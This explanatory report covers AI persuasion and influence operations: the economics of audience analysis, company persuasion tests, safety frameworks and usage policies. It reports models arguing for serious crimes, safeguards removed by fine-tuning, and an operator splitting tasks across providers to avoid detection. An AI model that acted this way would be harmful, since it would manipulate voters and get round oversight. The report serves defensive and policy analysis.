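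| Cost of conversations without the tool | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Worth of better wording | $2,400 | $239,000 |
| Worth of halving the cost of a conversation | $25,000 | $2.5 million |
| Would pay $100,000 for the analysis | No | Yes |
| Gain from a free copy | $2,400 or $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain as a share of conversation costs | 5% or 50% | 2% |

Better wording is worth what the campaign would otherwise spend on extra conversations to gain the same number of points. A free copy of the tool saves the state more money, but it saves the small group a larger share of its budget. The size of the saving depends on what the tool does. A 50% saving might turn a failing campaign into a successful one, but a 5% saving is unlikely to.

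Small groups can also share the cost by hiring a firm. Goldstein and colleagues expected in 2023 that AI would give propagandists for hire an advantage, and the same applies to audience analysis. A firm with 20 clients of this size reaches 200,000 people. At that scale, the analysis pays for itself if it halves the cost of conversations, but not if it only improves the wording. Small groups may therefore be able to buy analysis that is valuable enough to worry about, without relying on a leak, if one map suits several clients.

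Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) finds that AI has largely closed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed hacking groups and individual hackers. Persuasion may not follow the same pattern, because it requires people to listen, while a hacker can break into a system without anyone's cooperation. Hackenburg and colleagues think cheap persuasive AI could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals, but that influence could also become concentrated among governments, companies and campaigns that can afford the most capable systems.

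Tools can also leak, or their makers can sell them to new customers, as the spread of the data behind Cambridge Analytica's profiles shows. Leaking or selling a tool that fails either test may violate the privacy of the people it describes without making a campaign more persuasive.

### Arguments that the help is small

The main argument that defensive tools give attackers little new is that advertising platforms and marketing tools already supply audience analysis. For well-funded states, this is probably right in most cases. A state can hire a firm, buy data and run its own surveys, so a free copy of a defensive tool saves it little beyond the price of the analysis. The argument is weaker for a small covert group, which may lack both the money and a plausible identity to show a supplier. It is also weaker for data that no company sells, such as measured changes in opinion.

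The finding that personalization adds little is relevant to the second test. If personalization adds 0.43 percentage points, even a free tool lowers the cost per point in the example only from 56 to 53 cents. The percentage saved does not depend on the size of the campaign, so this applies to both states and small groups. The finding does not cover recipient selection.

Defenders also start with less information, because they have to work out from scattered traces which audience an attacker chose. An attacker can also try messages on the target population and see who reacts, which DARPA's rules prohibited its research teams from doing. The same tool may therefore add more to a defender's knowledge than to an attacker's. That is a good reason to build it, but it does not settle either test, because a tool that helps defenders a great deal can still help attackers somewhat.

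The remaining objection is that an attacker's main limit is reaching people. GoLaxy had records on nearly everyone in Taiwan but few accounts to reach them with, and the covert chatbot in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* rarely had a chance to make its argument. If hardly anyone hears the message, knowing more about the audience seems pointless.

But this objection applies only to tools that improve the message. A tool that finds willing listeners becomes more valuable when attention is scarce, and attention may become harder to get as more campaigns compete for it. The head of a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and one voter in Ohio reported getting up to five a day.

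The disagreement therefore depends on whether an attacker can find willing listeners more cheaply with a defender's map than through an advertising platform. Platforms have a large advantage because they see what people click on and can correct their predictions within hours, while a map of public posts leaves out silent readers. Researchers could test this by running the same harmless advertisement twice, once to an audience chosen by the platform and once to an audience chosen with the map, and comparing the cost per conversation and the change in opinion. Without such a test, the 40,000 in the example is only what a good map would be worth if someone had one.

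## How AI companies and public institutes test models for persuasion

AI companies and public institutes test models for persuasion, but they rarely test whether a model can find people who are receptive to a message. Most of their tests measure how well a model persuades one person, or whether it will attempt to. Companies publish many of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

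### Games between two models

The cheapest tests need no human participants. OpenAI's February 2025 *Deep research system card* describes two games in which the tested model tries to influence GPT-4o. In MakeMePay, GPT-4o has just received $100, and the tested model plays a con artist who wants some of it. OpenAI runs 1,000 conversations and records how often GPT-4o pays and how much. In MakeMeSay, the tested model has a secret codeword, such as "crate". It wins if GPT-4o says the word first and can't guess the codeword afterwards.

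OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, from the same month, reports the highest scores for GPT-4.5:

| Tested model | MakeMePay: conversations with a payment | MakeMeSay: games won |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 57% | 72% |
| o3-mini | | 62% |
| Deep research, without web access | 36% | 24% |

GPT-4.5 often succeeded by asking for only $2 or $3. Deep research, a tool for writing long reports, persuaded GPT-4o less often than GPT-4.5 did but collected more money. It took 21% of the money available, an average of $21 per conversation, or about $58 for each conversation that ended in a payment.

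OpenAI uses GPT-4o as the target in every game, so it can compare models quickly and cheaply. But the games only measure what works on GPT-4o, and Proma and colleagues found that models are poor at imitating how people change their beliefs. GPT-4.5's 72% success rate therefore doesn't show how many people it could trick.

OpenAI rated both models a medium risk for persuasion in 2025, but its headline ratings no longer include persuasion in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. The safety overview in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers hacking, attempts to bypass safeguards, and misaligned behaviour, but not persuasion. OpenAI may still run the games internally, but the scores from early 2025 are for models that are now far out of date.

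### Model text against human text

OpenAI's ChangeMyView test used a Reddit forum of the same name, where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Models wrote replies to existing posts. Human raters then saw a post with either a model's reply or a persuasive human reply from the forum, and scored the reply from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 ratings and calculated how often a random model reply would score higher than a random human one. The rate was roughly 80 to 90% for deep research and the other models, which put them in the 80th to 90th percentile.

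A percentile doesn't show how large the advantage is. If every model reply scored 4.1 and every human reply 4.0, the model would be at the 100th percentile despite having almost no lead. The raters also judged how persuasive a reply seemed, not whether it changed their minds. OpenAI left ChangeMyView out of the persuasion tests in the GPT-4.5 system card.

A 2024 Anthropic study, now mainly of historical interest, improved on this by having participants rate their agreement with a claim before and after reading an argument by a person or a Claude model. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus could persuade as well as human writers if it had the right instructions. The arguments were fixed texts, so the model could not adapt them to a reader or answer objections.

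### Google DeepMind's manipulation tests

Google DeepMind tests for "harmful manipulation", a narrower category than persuasion. Its concern is that someone could misuse a model to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in direct conversation, in ways that could cause severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2026). The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four areas of severe risk, alongside weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and automated AI research.

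Google DeepMind measures how often a model tries to manipulate (propensity) separately from how often it succeeds (efficacy). Gemini 3 Pro tried more often than earlier models, but the company reported no evidence that it succeeded more often. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) dispute how reassuring this is, because the average odds of a change in belief roughly doubled between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Doubling the odds would raise a 10% chance to 18%. The margins of error covered almost the whole chart, so the test could not show whether the increase was real.

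Kowal and colleagues think a real increase is the most likely explanation. That is the best single guess, but margins this wide are also compatible with no change. More importantly, a safety test should be able to rule out a dangerous increase, and this one is too imprecise to do so. It is unclear whether Gemini 4, the successor, is more or less manipulative.

### Comparing companies' models on the same people

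Company tests are hard to compare because each company uses its own design. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested models from four companies in the same two experiments, with 19,145 participants. The issues were raising the American minimum wage to $15 and letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees. The effects below are differences in the share of people who supported the model's side, not changes on an attitude scale.

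In the first experiment, run in August 2025, the models moved that share by an average of 20.3 pp on college fees, compared with 13.5 pp for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the models averaged 13.6 pp. The video for that issue was blank because of a technical fault, so the researchers used an earlier study to estimate its effect at 5.9 pp. The older Claude models in the cost study by Chen, Kalla and others showed no advantage over advertisements. The newer models do show one, but they also supplied a median of 614 words, far more than fits into a one-minute video.

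The second experiment, in November 2025, used newer models. Each argued against the participant's existing opinion, and half of the conversations used the facts-and-evidence instruction from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues:

| Model | Average effect | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 pp | 17.4 pp | 20.3 pp |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 pp | 20.4 pp | 11.0 pp |
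| Gemini 3 | 14.7 pp | 15.9 pp | 13.6 pp |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 pp | 10.4 pp | 13.7 pp |

Chen and colleagues conclude that Claude models are the most persuasive and Grok the least. The gap between those two is fairly secure, but GPT-5 drops from first place to last when the instruction changes. This is probably not chance, because GPT-4.1 showed a similar drop in the first experiment, from 17.1 to 12.7 pp. For the other three models in the table, the differences between instructions could be chance. A company that tests a model with only one instruction may therefore seriously underestimate how persuasive it is.

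This also weakens the earlier finding that facts make models more persuasive, because the same instruction had no overall benefit here. To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations from 1 to 5 on each of ten strategies. Each extra point for urging people to act, for example by signing a petition, was associated with 0.38 points more opinion change on a five-point scale, compared with 0.007 for citing sources and numbers. But a chatbot may suggest signing a petition only once the other person has started to agree, so urging action could be a result of persuasion as well as a cause. The evidence rating also measures how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made.

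### Ability and willingness

A model that could persuade people to commit violence is less dangerous if it refuses to try. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, therefore measured willingness separately. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval, or APE, works like this:

1. The tested model receives an instruction to persuade a user of a statement. There are 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and serious crimes.
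2. GPT-4o plays a user who rejects the statement.
3. The two models talk for three rounds.
4. Other models label each message as an attempt to persuade, a reply without an attempt, or a refusal.

The test doesn't measure whether the simulated user changes its mind, which avoids the main weakness of OpenAI's games. Three researchers labelled a sample of messages, and their majority verdict matched the automatic label 84% of the time. GPT-4o's attempt rate on the most harmful statements ranged from 56% to 74% depending on which models did the labelling and played the user, so large differences are more informative than exact percentages.

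In one comparison, GPT-4o refused all 100 requests to help with a serious crime, but it argued for committing the same crimes in 59 of 100 conversations. Its safety training apparently covered helping with a crime much better than encouraging somebody else to commit one. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, by FAR.AI, the research organisation that developed the test, reports that after FAR.AI told the companies what it had found, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts at such persuasion.

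A later run, published in February 2026, found that this progress had not lasted at Google:

| Model | Attempts on the most harmful statements |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

The GPT and Claude results show that companies can train models to refuse extreme requests, such as arguing for mass murder. These results are less relevant to influence operations, which usually argue about topics like tariffs or elections. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20% of persuasion requests about conspiracy theories and undermining human control over AI. In the original test, most models argued for controversial political positions almost every time they were asked. This is partly deliberate, since writing a persuasive essay or speech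 is legitimate work.

A model's willingness to attempt persuasion matters most when people use a commercial model without modifying it. More skilled operators can remove refusals or choose models that don't refuse, so tests of persuasive ability are a better guide to the risk they pose. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service to ignore its safeguards, it attempted persuasion on 93 to 100% of statements in each category of serious crime. In *Reproducing FAR.AI's study on LLMs*, Begmuratov tested four open-weight models on 100 conspiracy theories, and the models argued for 85 to 100% of the theories.

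APE tests whether a model obeys instructions to persuade, so it cannot show whether the model would start persuading people without being told to. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) removed the instruction to persuade and shifted the internal activity of a small open-weight model towards traits such as evil or flattery. This did not significantly change how often the model tried to persuade, and it made no attempts on the most harmful statements. Because the model was small and dates from 2024, the results provide little evidence about current models, but the same method could be used to test them.

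### Testing each stage of training

An October 2026 experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues shows how training can change both willingness and ability. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that someone had already altered to refuse less. It still rejected requests to make texts more persuasive, so the researchers trained it in stages:

1. They trained it on conspiracy websites until it stopped refusing.
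2. They trained it to imitate arguments from Anthropic's 2024 study.
3. They gave it pairs of those arguments on the same claim and trained it to prefer the one that had changed a reader's opinion more.

They saved a version after each stage. Each of the 835 American participants read texts on ten political issues, either all neutral or all written by the same model. All the models received the reader's age, gender, education, ethnicity, employment, politics and a personal value.

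| Source of the texts | Average opinion change, in scale points |
|---|---|
| Neutral text | 0.06 |
| Model after conspiracy training | 0.10 |
| After imitating persuasive arguments | 0.18 |
| After learning which arguments worked better | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.05 |

Imitation added 0.30 standard deviations to the conspiracy model's effect. The last stage added 0.03, but each group had about 175 people, so the true gain could be as high as 0.24. By contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that selecting replies by their predicted effect increased persuasion, while imitation hardly helped.

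The difference may arise because the first stage trained the model on conspiracy websites, which are probably poor examples of short political arguments, and imitation then repaired the damage. No group read texts by the original Llama model, so it is unclear whether the training made it more persuasive overall. The GPT-4 result is also doubtful, because a supplementary analysis puts it 0.13 points ahead of the neutral text for people with typical starting opinions, which does not fit the averages in the table.

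For audience analysis, the source of the training data matters more than the exact gain. Anthropic published its test data, and two years later other researchers used it to train a model to persuade. The record of which arguments changed opinions added little in this case, though one might have expected it to be the most useful part for an attacker.

### Tests of whole campaigns

Anthropic has moved from testing single arguments to testing influence operations. Its *Election safeguards update* describes simulated conversations that follow the steps a malicious user might take. The conversations test whether a model is willing to help such a user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Claude Opus 4.7 in 94%.

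Before releasing Opus 4.7 and a more capable model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic also tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a campaign without human help. With their normal training and safeguards, the models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure ability, only these two models completed more than half the tasks.

*Agentic Influence Campaigns* summarizes the test described in the Mythos Preview system card. The model operates on a simulated social media platform, with moderators and other users who push back. One scenario is a campaign of fake grassroots accounts meant to discourage people from voting. The test covers personalized targeting at scale, so it is closer to audience analysis than any of OpenAI's games.

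Completing these tasks doesn't show that a model can persuade anyone. A model might create accounts, divide an audience into groups and post on schedule but reach nobody, like many of the real operations in OpenAI's reports. Simulated moderators may also be easier to fool than real ones. The result is good evidence that AI can lower a campaign's cost by replacing some of its staff, but it gives no estimate of persuasive effect to use in the cost formula.

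Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 acknowledges opposing views in political discussions substantially more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. This test measures balance in ordinary use and would not show whether someone could get the model to campaign.

### Gaps in coverage

The table compares what these tests cover. It also includes the eight-week chatbot experiment by Velez and colleagues because that experiment covers things the tests leave out.

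| Test | Personal data given to the model | Model chooses or ranks an audience | Length | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakeMePay and MakeMeSay | None | No | One conversation | No |
| ChangeMyView | The person's post | No | One reply | No |
| Comparison of four companies' models | At most the starting opinion | No | One conversation | No |
| Attempt to Persuade Eval | A simulated user's opinion | No | Three rounds | No |
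| Training-stage experiment | A profile, for every model | No | Ten texts | No |
| Autonomous campaign test | Covers personalized targeting | Possibly | A simulated campaign | Only in simulation |
| Eight-week chatbot experiment | Summaries from users' previous chatbots | No | Eight weeks | Yes, among enrolled users |

The effect of profile data is the smallest gap in this testing. Every model in the training-stage experiment had a profile, so the experiment couldn't measure what the profile added. The eight-week experiment couldn't either, because participants in all groups could bring a summary of their preferences from the AI they already used. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) isolated the effect of personal data in its large experiments. AISI concludes that training and instructions matter more, which gives testers a reason to examine those first.

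The choice of audience is a larger gap. Suppose two models each move random participants by 10 pp, so they get the same score in a test of one conversation. But the second model can also pick out responsive people from their profiles, well enough that those it picks move by 12.5 pp on average. If they are also twice as likely to reply, the difference grows:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
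| People contacted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who reply | 1% | 2% |
| Average effect on those who reply | 10 pp | 12.5 pp |
| Total points moved | 10,000 | 25,000 |

The second campaign achieves two and a half times as much as the first, but the test would not detect the difference. Random assignment makes these experiments trustworthy, but it also means the model doesn't choose its audience. Because participants are paid to stay, the model doesn't have to get them to reply either. Audience analysis could make the most difference to who is contacted and whether they reply, and an ordinary persuasion test holds both constant.

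OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in February 2025, writing in both system cards that real persuasion risk also depends on how people personalize content, distribute it and present it over time. It said it was reconsidering its approach. Two games with a fixed opponent cannot measure repeated exposure or emotional dependence, which OpenAI said the influence operations it had detected often relied on.

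A short test can also overestimate a model's persuasive effect over a longer period. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, one open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion, even though the covert group had 92,308 sessions with the chatbot. Multiplying the effect of one open conversation by the number of sessions would have greatly overestimated the effect of the covert persuasion.

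An institute could test audience selection without contacting anyone new. It would give a model the questionnaire answers from a finished persuasion experiment, hide the results, and ask it to rank participants by how much their views would change. It could then compare the persuasive effect in the top and bottom halves of the ranking. The open-weight models that Proma and colleagues tested did poorly at a similar task, but the strongest models might do better. The test would not measure how likely people are to reply to a stranger.

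Testers still have good reasons to prefer a single conversation. It takes minutes, so a company can test a model before release and repeat the test with the next one. The eight-week experiment took twelve weeks including preparation, and a company might have replaced the model by then. The experiment was also too imprecise to compare models. Its estimate of 0.034 standard deviations had a standard error of 0.018, so it could not have distinguished the model from one that was 50% more persuasive.

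Short tests with paid volunteers are also easier to justify ethically. Volunteers can consent in advance and be debriefed a few minutes later, whereas a realistic test of reach would mean contacting strangers who had not consented. A good test of susceptibility would need profiles linked to measured changes in opinion, the kind of data an attacker would most want. An institute that built such a test would have to keep the records private and publish only the scores.

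## How AI companies restrict persuasive use of their models

Testing a model's persuasive ability protects people only if the developer has decided how to respond to a bad result. AI companies write these decisions into safety frameworks, which set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a company will add safeguards or hold a model back. They also publish usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model, regardless of its capabilities. Companies currently restrict persuasive use mainly through these usage policies.

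### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and graded each risk from low to critical. It dropped persuasion in the revision of 15 April 2025. *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, lists the remaining categories as biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

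Under the revised framework, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. According to a company statement quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, OpenAI made the change because persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also thought many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on C2PA, a technical standard for recording where a picture or video came from, and on state laws about the origin of AI content.

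Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI treats the harm from persuasion as mundane and reversible, and doubts the harm will stay that way as models improve. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk and might now see it as an issue for society and regulators.

The evidence on how long persuasion lasts partly supports OpenAI. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on opinions disappeared on its own within about ten months. But an election result stands even if voters' opinions later revert, so a campaign needs the effect to last only until polling day. C2PA is also little help against a persuasive conversation, because there is no image to check. OpenAI had a reasonable case for ranking persuasion below biological weapons, but a weaker one for no longer rating it at all.

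OpenAI can respond quickly to a finding in a risk category it tracks, such as cybersecurity. In August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. Persuasion has not been a tracked category since April 2025, so a persuasion score can no longer trigger the same process.

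OpenAI does cover persuasion in a newer document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The framework defines "harmful manipulation" as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. It sets three risk tiers each for hacking, CBRN and loss of control over a model, but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach to manipulation "exploratory". The company promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but it has not described what level of manipulation risk would be unacceptable.

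OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence against influence operations than testing before it. This is plausible because much of the harm depends on accounts and audiences that a test of one conversation doesn't include. But OpenAI can monitor only what people do on its own systems. If a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters), a test before release is the developer's last chance to find a problem and hold the model back.

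### Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025. Under version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", does so "over the course of interactions with the model", and is likely to cause additional harm "at severe scale" as a result. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI.

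Google DeepMind describes what should happen as a model approaches and reaches this level:

1. The company tests a new frontier model before its first external release. An alert threshold gives warning that the model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment.
2. If the model crosses the alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the critical level and prepare a response.
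3. If it reaches the critical level, the company adds safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring or checks on users' identity. It also writes a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
4. An internal governance body decides whether to allow external release.
5. The company protects the weights against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, though not to the standard it recommends for models that can automate AI research.

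Google DeepMind expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself, so it doesn't recommend stronger security. It also calls the threshold exploratory and may change it substantially.

The threshold contains no number, so two careful people could apply it to the same results and disagree. A conversation's effect may also seem substantial on the day and trivial months later. The threshold requires a change in both belief and behaviour, and the petition experiments suggest that one is a poor guide to the other. When Google introduced the threshold, it told Axios that it had developed new tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). Such tests can measure both outcomes, but someone still has to decide how large a change crosses the threshold.

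The second part of the wording matters most for audience analysis because it describes people who interact with the model. If a model only identified receptive groups, and a campaign then sent them fixed messages, the model might never reach the threshold, however well it chose the groups.

Google DeepMind has also left itself two ways to release a model that reaches the threshold. It can take into account that other public models are equally capable and have weaker safeguards, and it can publish the weights if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The first exception is logical, because a release adds little risk when people can already use such models. But it also means that Google can lower its own standard when a competitor is careless.

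### Anthropic's voluntary and legal frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of 8 July, has no threshold for persuasion. Its four thresholds concern known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic reserves this policy for catastrophes, such as those that threaten human existence or destabilise global systems, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. Where people rely heavily on AI, the scaling policy also calls for developers to show that their models are not inclined to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users, but that would not stop a person from using an obedient model to manipulate somebody else.

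Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a second framework for legal purposes, called the Frontier Compliance Framework. When Anthropic announced it in December 2025, its list of risks did not include manipulation. By 23 July 2026, Anthropic's overview of its commitments included manipulation and described a system of tiers for evaluating models against the listed risks.

Both companies therefore include persuasion in the framework they wrote for regulators but not in the one they designed for themselves. The pressure to include it probably comes from Europe. The December announcement was about a Californian law on catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework, which covers both that law and the EU's rules, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as an example of severe harm. An influence operation would rarely cause harm on that scale, and proving that it had would be even harder.

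### What the EU's code asks for

The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI (2025) is a voluntary guide to two articles of the EU's AI Act. Following it helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not conclusively prove it. The code treats harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, along with CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control. Its definition of harmful manipulation covers the distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers, and mentions personalised targeting, which is closer to audience analysis than anything in Google DeepMind's threshold.

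Companies that sign the code agree to reduce these risks throughout a model's life and to protect the model against theft (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Treatment*, 2025). They must also base decisions to develop or release a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable, and make particular people responsible for each part of the process (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). OpenAI documents its assessments in a report on each model covered by the code and decides at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

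The code doesn't specify how persuasive a model may be, so each company has to decide what is acceptable. OpenAI's framework, for example, lists manipulation as a systemic risk but estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks. The code has still had some effect, because it gives regulators a reason to ask OpenAI why it left out the estimates for manipulation.

### Usage policies on campaigns and voter profiling

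Usage policies apply from the day a model becomes available, regardless of its test scores. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents. It bans fake personas and media outlets, hidden sponsorship of messages meant to influence public opinion, and networks of accounts that hide their common source. It also forbids customers from building or improving tools designed for deceptive campaigns, or selling such campaigns as a service. One clause covers the newer tactic of planting misleading websites so that search engines and AI systems repeat their content.

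Anthropic does not ban political campaigning as such. In 2025 it replaced broader restrictions with bans on deceptive or disruptive uses and on "voter and campaign targeting". The November 2026 policy no longer has a clause naming voter targeting. Customers still may not track people's online activities or associations without consent, rate people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without telling them or getting their consent, or use biometric data to infer political opinions. But Anthropic permits "aggregated or anonymized analysis" unless it serves a banned surveillance purpose. A campaign that divides voters into groups and writes openly to each group could therefore comply.

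OpenAI is stricter about campaigns. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026, version of 20 October) prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and OpenAI does not accept political advertisements. Campaigns may use its tools for internal briefings, planning, translation and administration. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, suggests that worries about microtargeting led to the ban. He also notes that OpenAI's formal policy prohibited any use for political campaigning, which seems to rule out the briefings and planning too. "Planning" could include deciding which voters to contact, so OpenAI may forbid the targeted messages while allowing the analysis behind them.

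Other companies had published less when Bernard compared them in June 2026. Google's election page relied on its rules for search, advertising and YouTube, and did not discuss how the company prevents people from making deceptive content with Gemini. Meta prohibits using its Llama models to create or promote disinformation, but its election statement did not mention safeguards for them. xAI had no clear election policy.

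### Election measures in 2026

Most of the companies' work on the 2026 American midterms concerned facts about voting and fake images, and it would not catch a text that was well argued and truthful but one-sided. ChatGPT and Claude both provided voting information from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit, and The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Claude also got live results. OpenAI added invisible watermarks to generated images and had ChatGPT draw scenes of election interference as cartoons, so that nobody would mistake them for photographs.

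Detection and investigation do apply to influence operations. Anthropic uses automated classifiers to look for violations and has a team that investigates coordinated abuse. In its October 2026 post on the midterms, Anthropic estimated that about 0.002% of conversations broke its election rules. If that share comes directly from its sample of 250,000 conversations, it represents about five conversations, and the count could have been two or ten by chance alone. After the election, Anthropic reported that misuse had remained rare.

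That is probably true of open misuse, such as asking for a false polling date. The figure is less informative about covert operations, because one operator can do a lot of harm with a few conversations, and an operator who hides the purpose of a request may not be counted.

### One request under several policies

Suppose an analyst asks a model which groups in a border region are most likely to believe a story that foreign troops are poisoning the water. The answer could help a health ministry decide whom to reassure first, or help an influence operation decide where to spread the story. The table shows how the rules apply to this request and three possible follow-ups.

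| Request | Anthropic's usage policy | OpenAI's election rules |
|---|---|---|
| Which groups are most receptive, by age, district or media habits | Allows it as aggregated analysis, unless it serves a banned purpose | No rule against it, unless it serves election interference or deception |
| Which named residents would believe the story, based on their posts | Probably forbids it without their consent | Outside the election rules, though OpenAI's general policy restricts profiling |
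| Truthful messages to each group, sent openly by a candidate | Allows it, if automated messages don't hide that they come from AI | Forbids it at scale |
| The same messages from fake local accounts | Forbids it | Forbids it |

Meta's ban on disinformation would not cover the original request, because the analyst is asking about a false story rather than spreading one. Google's election page has no rule that settles whether the request is allowed.

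Anthropic also prohibits customers from doing some defensive work, such as identifying specific content for a government to censor. The analyst could ask who is receptive to the story but could not compile a list of posts for a ministry to suppress. Anthropic may agree to different terms with some government customers, so two analysts with the same request could face different rules.

Whether the original request is acceptable depends on how the analyst plans to use the answer, which is rarely clear from the request. Anthropic's ban on tools for deceptive campaigns is similarly hard to apply because it depends on the tool's intended purpose. Someone running an influence campaign can claim to work for a health ministry. They can also get the analysis from one company's model and have another company's model write the posts, so that neither company sees the whole plan. A company has more evidence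 than its model does, such as the account's earlier requests and links to other accounts, but much of it appears only after the model has answered.

Honest analysts probably ask for audience analysis more often than attackers do, so refusing everyone would mostly hurt the analysts. Answering also seems to give attackers little help, since they can usually buy similar descriptions of groups. A list of named people is more dangerous because an attacker could use it for intimidation. It makes sense to draw the line between groups and individuals, as Anthropic largely does, although the line blurs for very small groups, such as "retired teachers in this village", which may be four people.

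### Open-weight models and the case for monitoring

None of these controls binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Meta can write rules for Llama, but it cannot see what people ask a downloaded copy. Google DeepMind acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may let people remove its safeguards, and that some of the company's measures will do little for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

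Persuasion post-training can make a small open-weight model as persuasive as a commercial one, so a threshold that applies only to a developer's largest models could miss a small one that someone later trains to persuade. Anthropic forbids customers to train other models on Claude's answers without permission, but it would struggle to prove that a customer had done so in private.

This also affects commercial models, as Kowal and colleagues' tests of a retrained GPT-4o showed. In Fortune, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's April 2025 framework for no longer requiring safety tests of models given such further training. OpenAI can at least monitor how customers use a retrained model on its servers, which is impossible with a downloaded one.

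The usual defense of monitoring is that it still catches operators, because many of them keep using commercial models. OpenAI has reported such cases since February 2024, including operators who could have used open-weight models. Commercial models may write better or be more convenient. A company that finds one careless user can also learn about a much larger operation and warn others.

This reply is right about detection but claims too much if it means monitoring prevents campaigns. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi seems to have gone ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it. A lack of reported cases also doesn't show that a company's models aren't used for such campaigns. Bernard found no campaign involving Google's generative AI in Google's recent bulletin on influence operations, which could mean there were none or that Google missed them.

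Social media platforms can catch operators whichever model they use. A fake account has to appear in public to reach anyone, and platforms can detect it from signs of coordination even when a private model wrote every post. When a platform removes the account, the operator also loses the account's audience.

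## Safeguards and law for audience data and tools

Whoever builds a defensive audience map decides what it contains, who may use it and how long to keep it. Most restrictions make the map less useful to both attackers and defenders.

### Choices for the people who build the tools

| Safeguard | Misuse it makes harder | What the defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Report narratives but not people | Contacting or intimidating those who repeated a story | Knowing whom to warn |
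| Set a minimum group size | Picking out individuals in small groups | Sight of small communities, which may be the real target |
| Withhold susceptibility scores | Choosing recipients by their predicted response | Outside checks on whether the scores are right |
| Vet users | Access by strangers and open opponents | Help from volunteers and small newsrooms |
| Log queries | Unnoticed misuse by an approved user | Some secrecy, since the log shows what analysts are investigating |
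| Delete data | Later theft, sale or reuse | Comparison with past campaigns |
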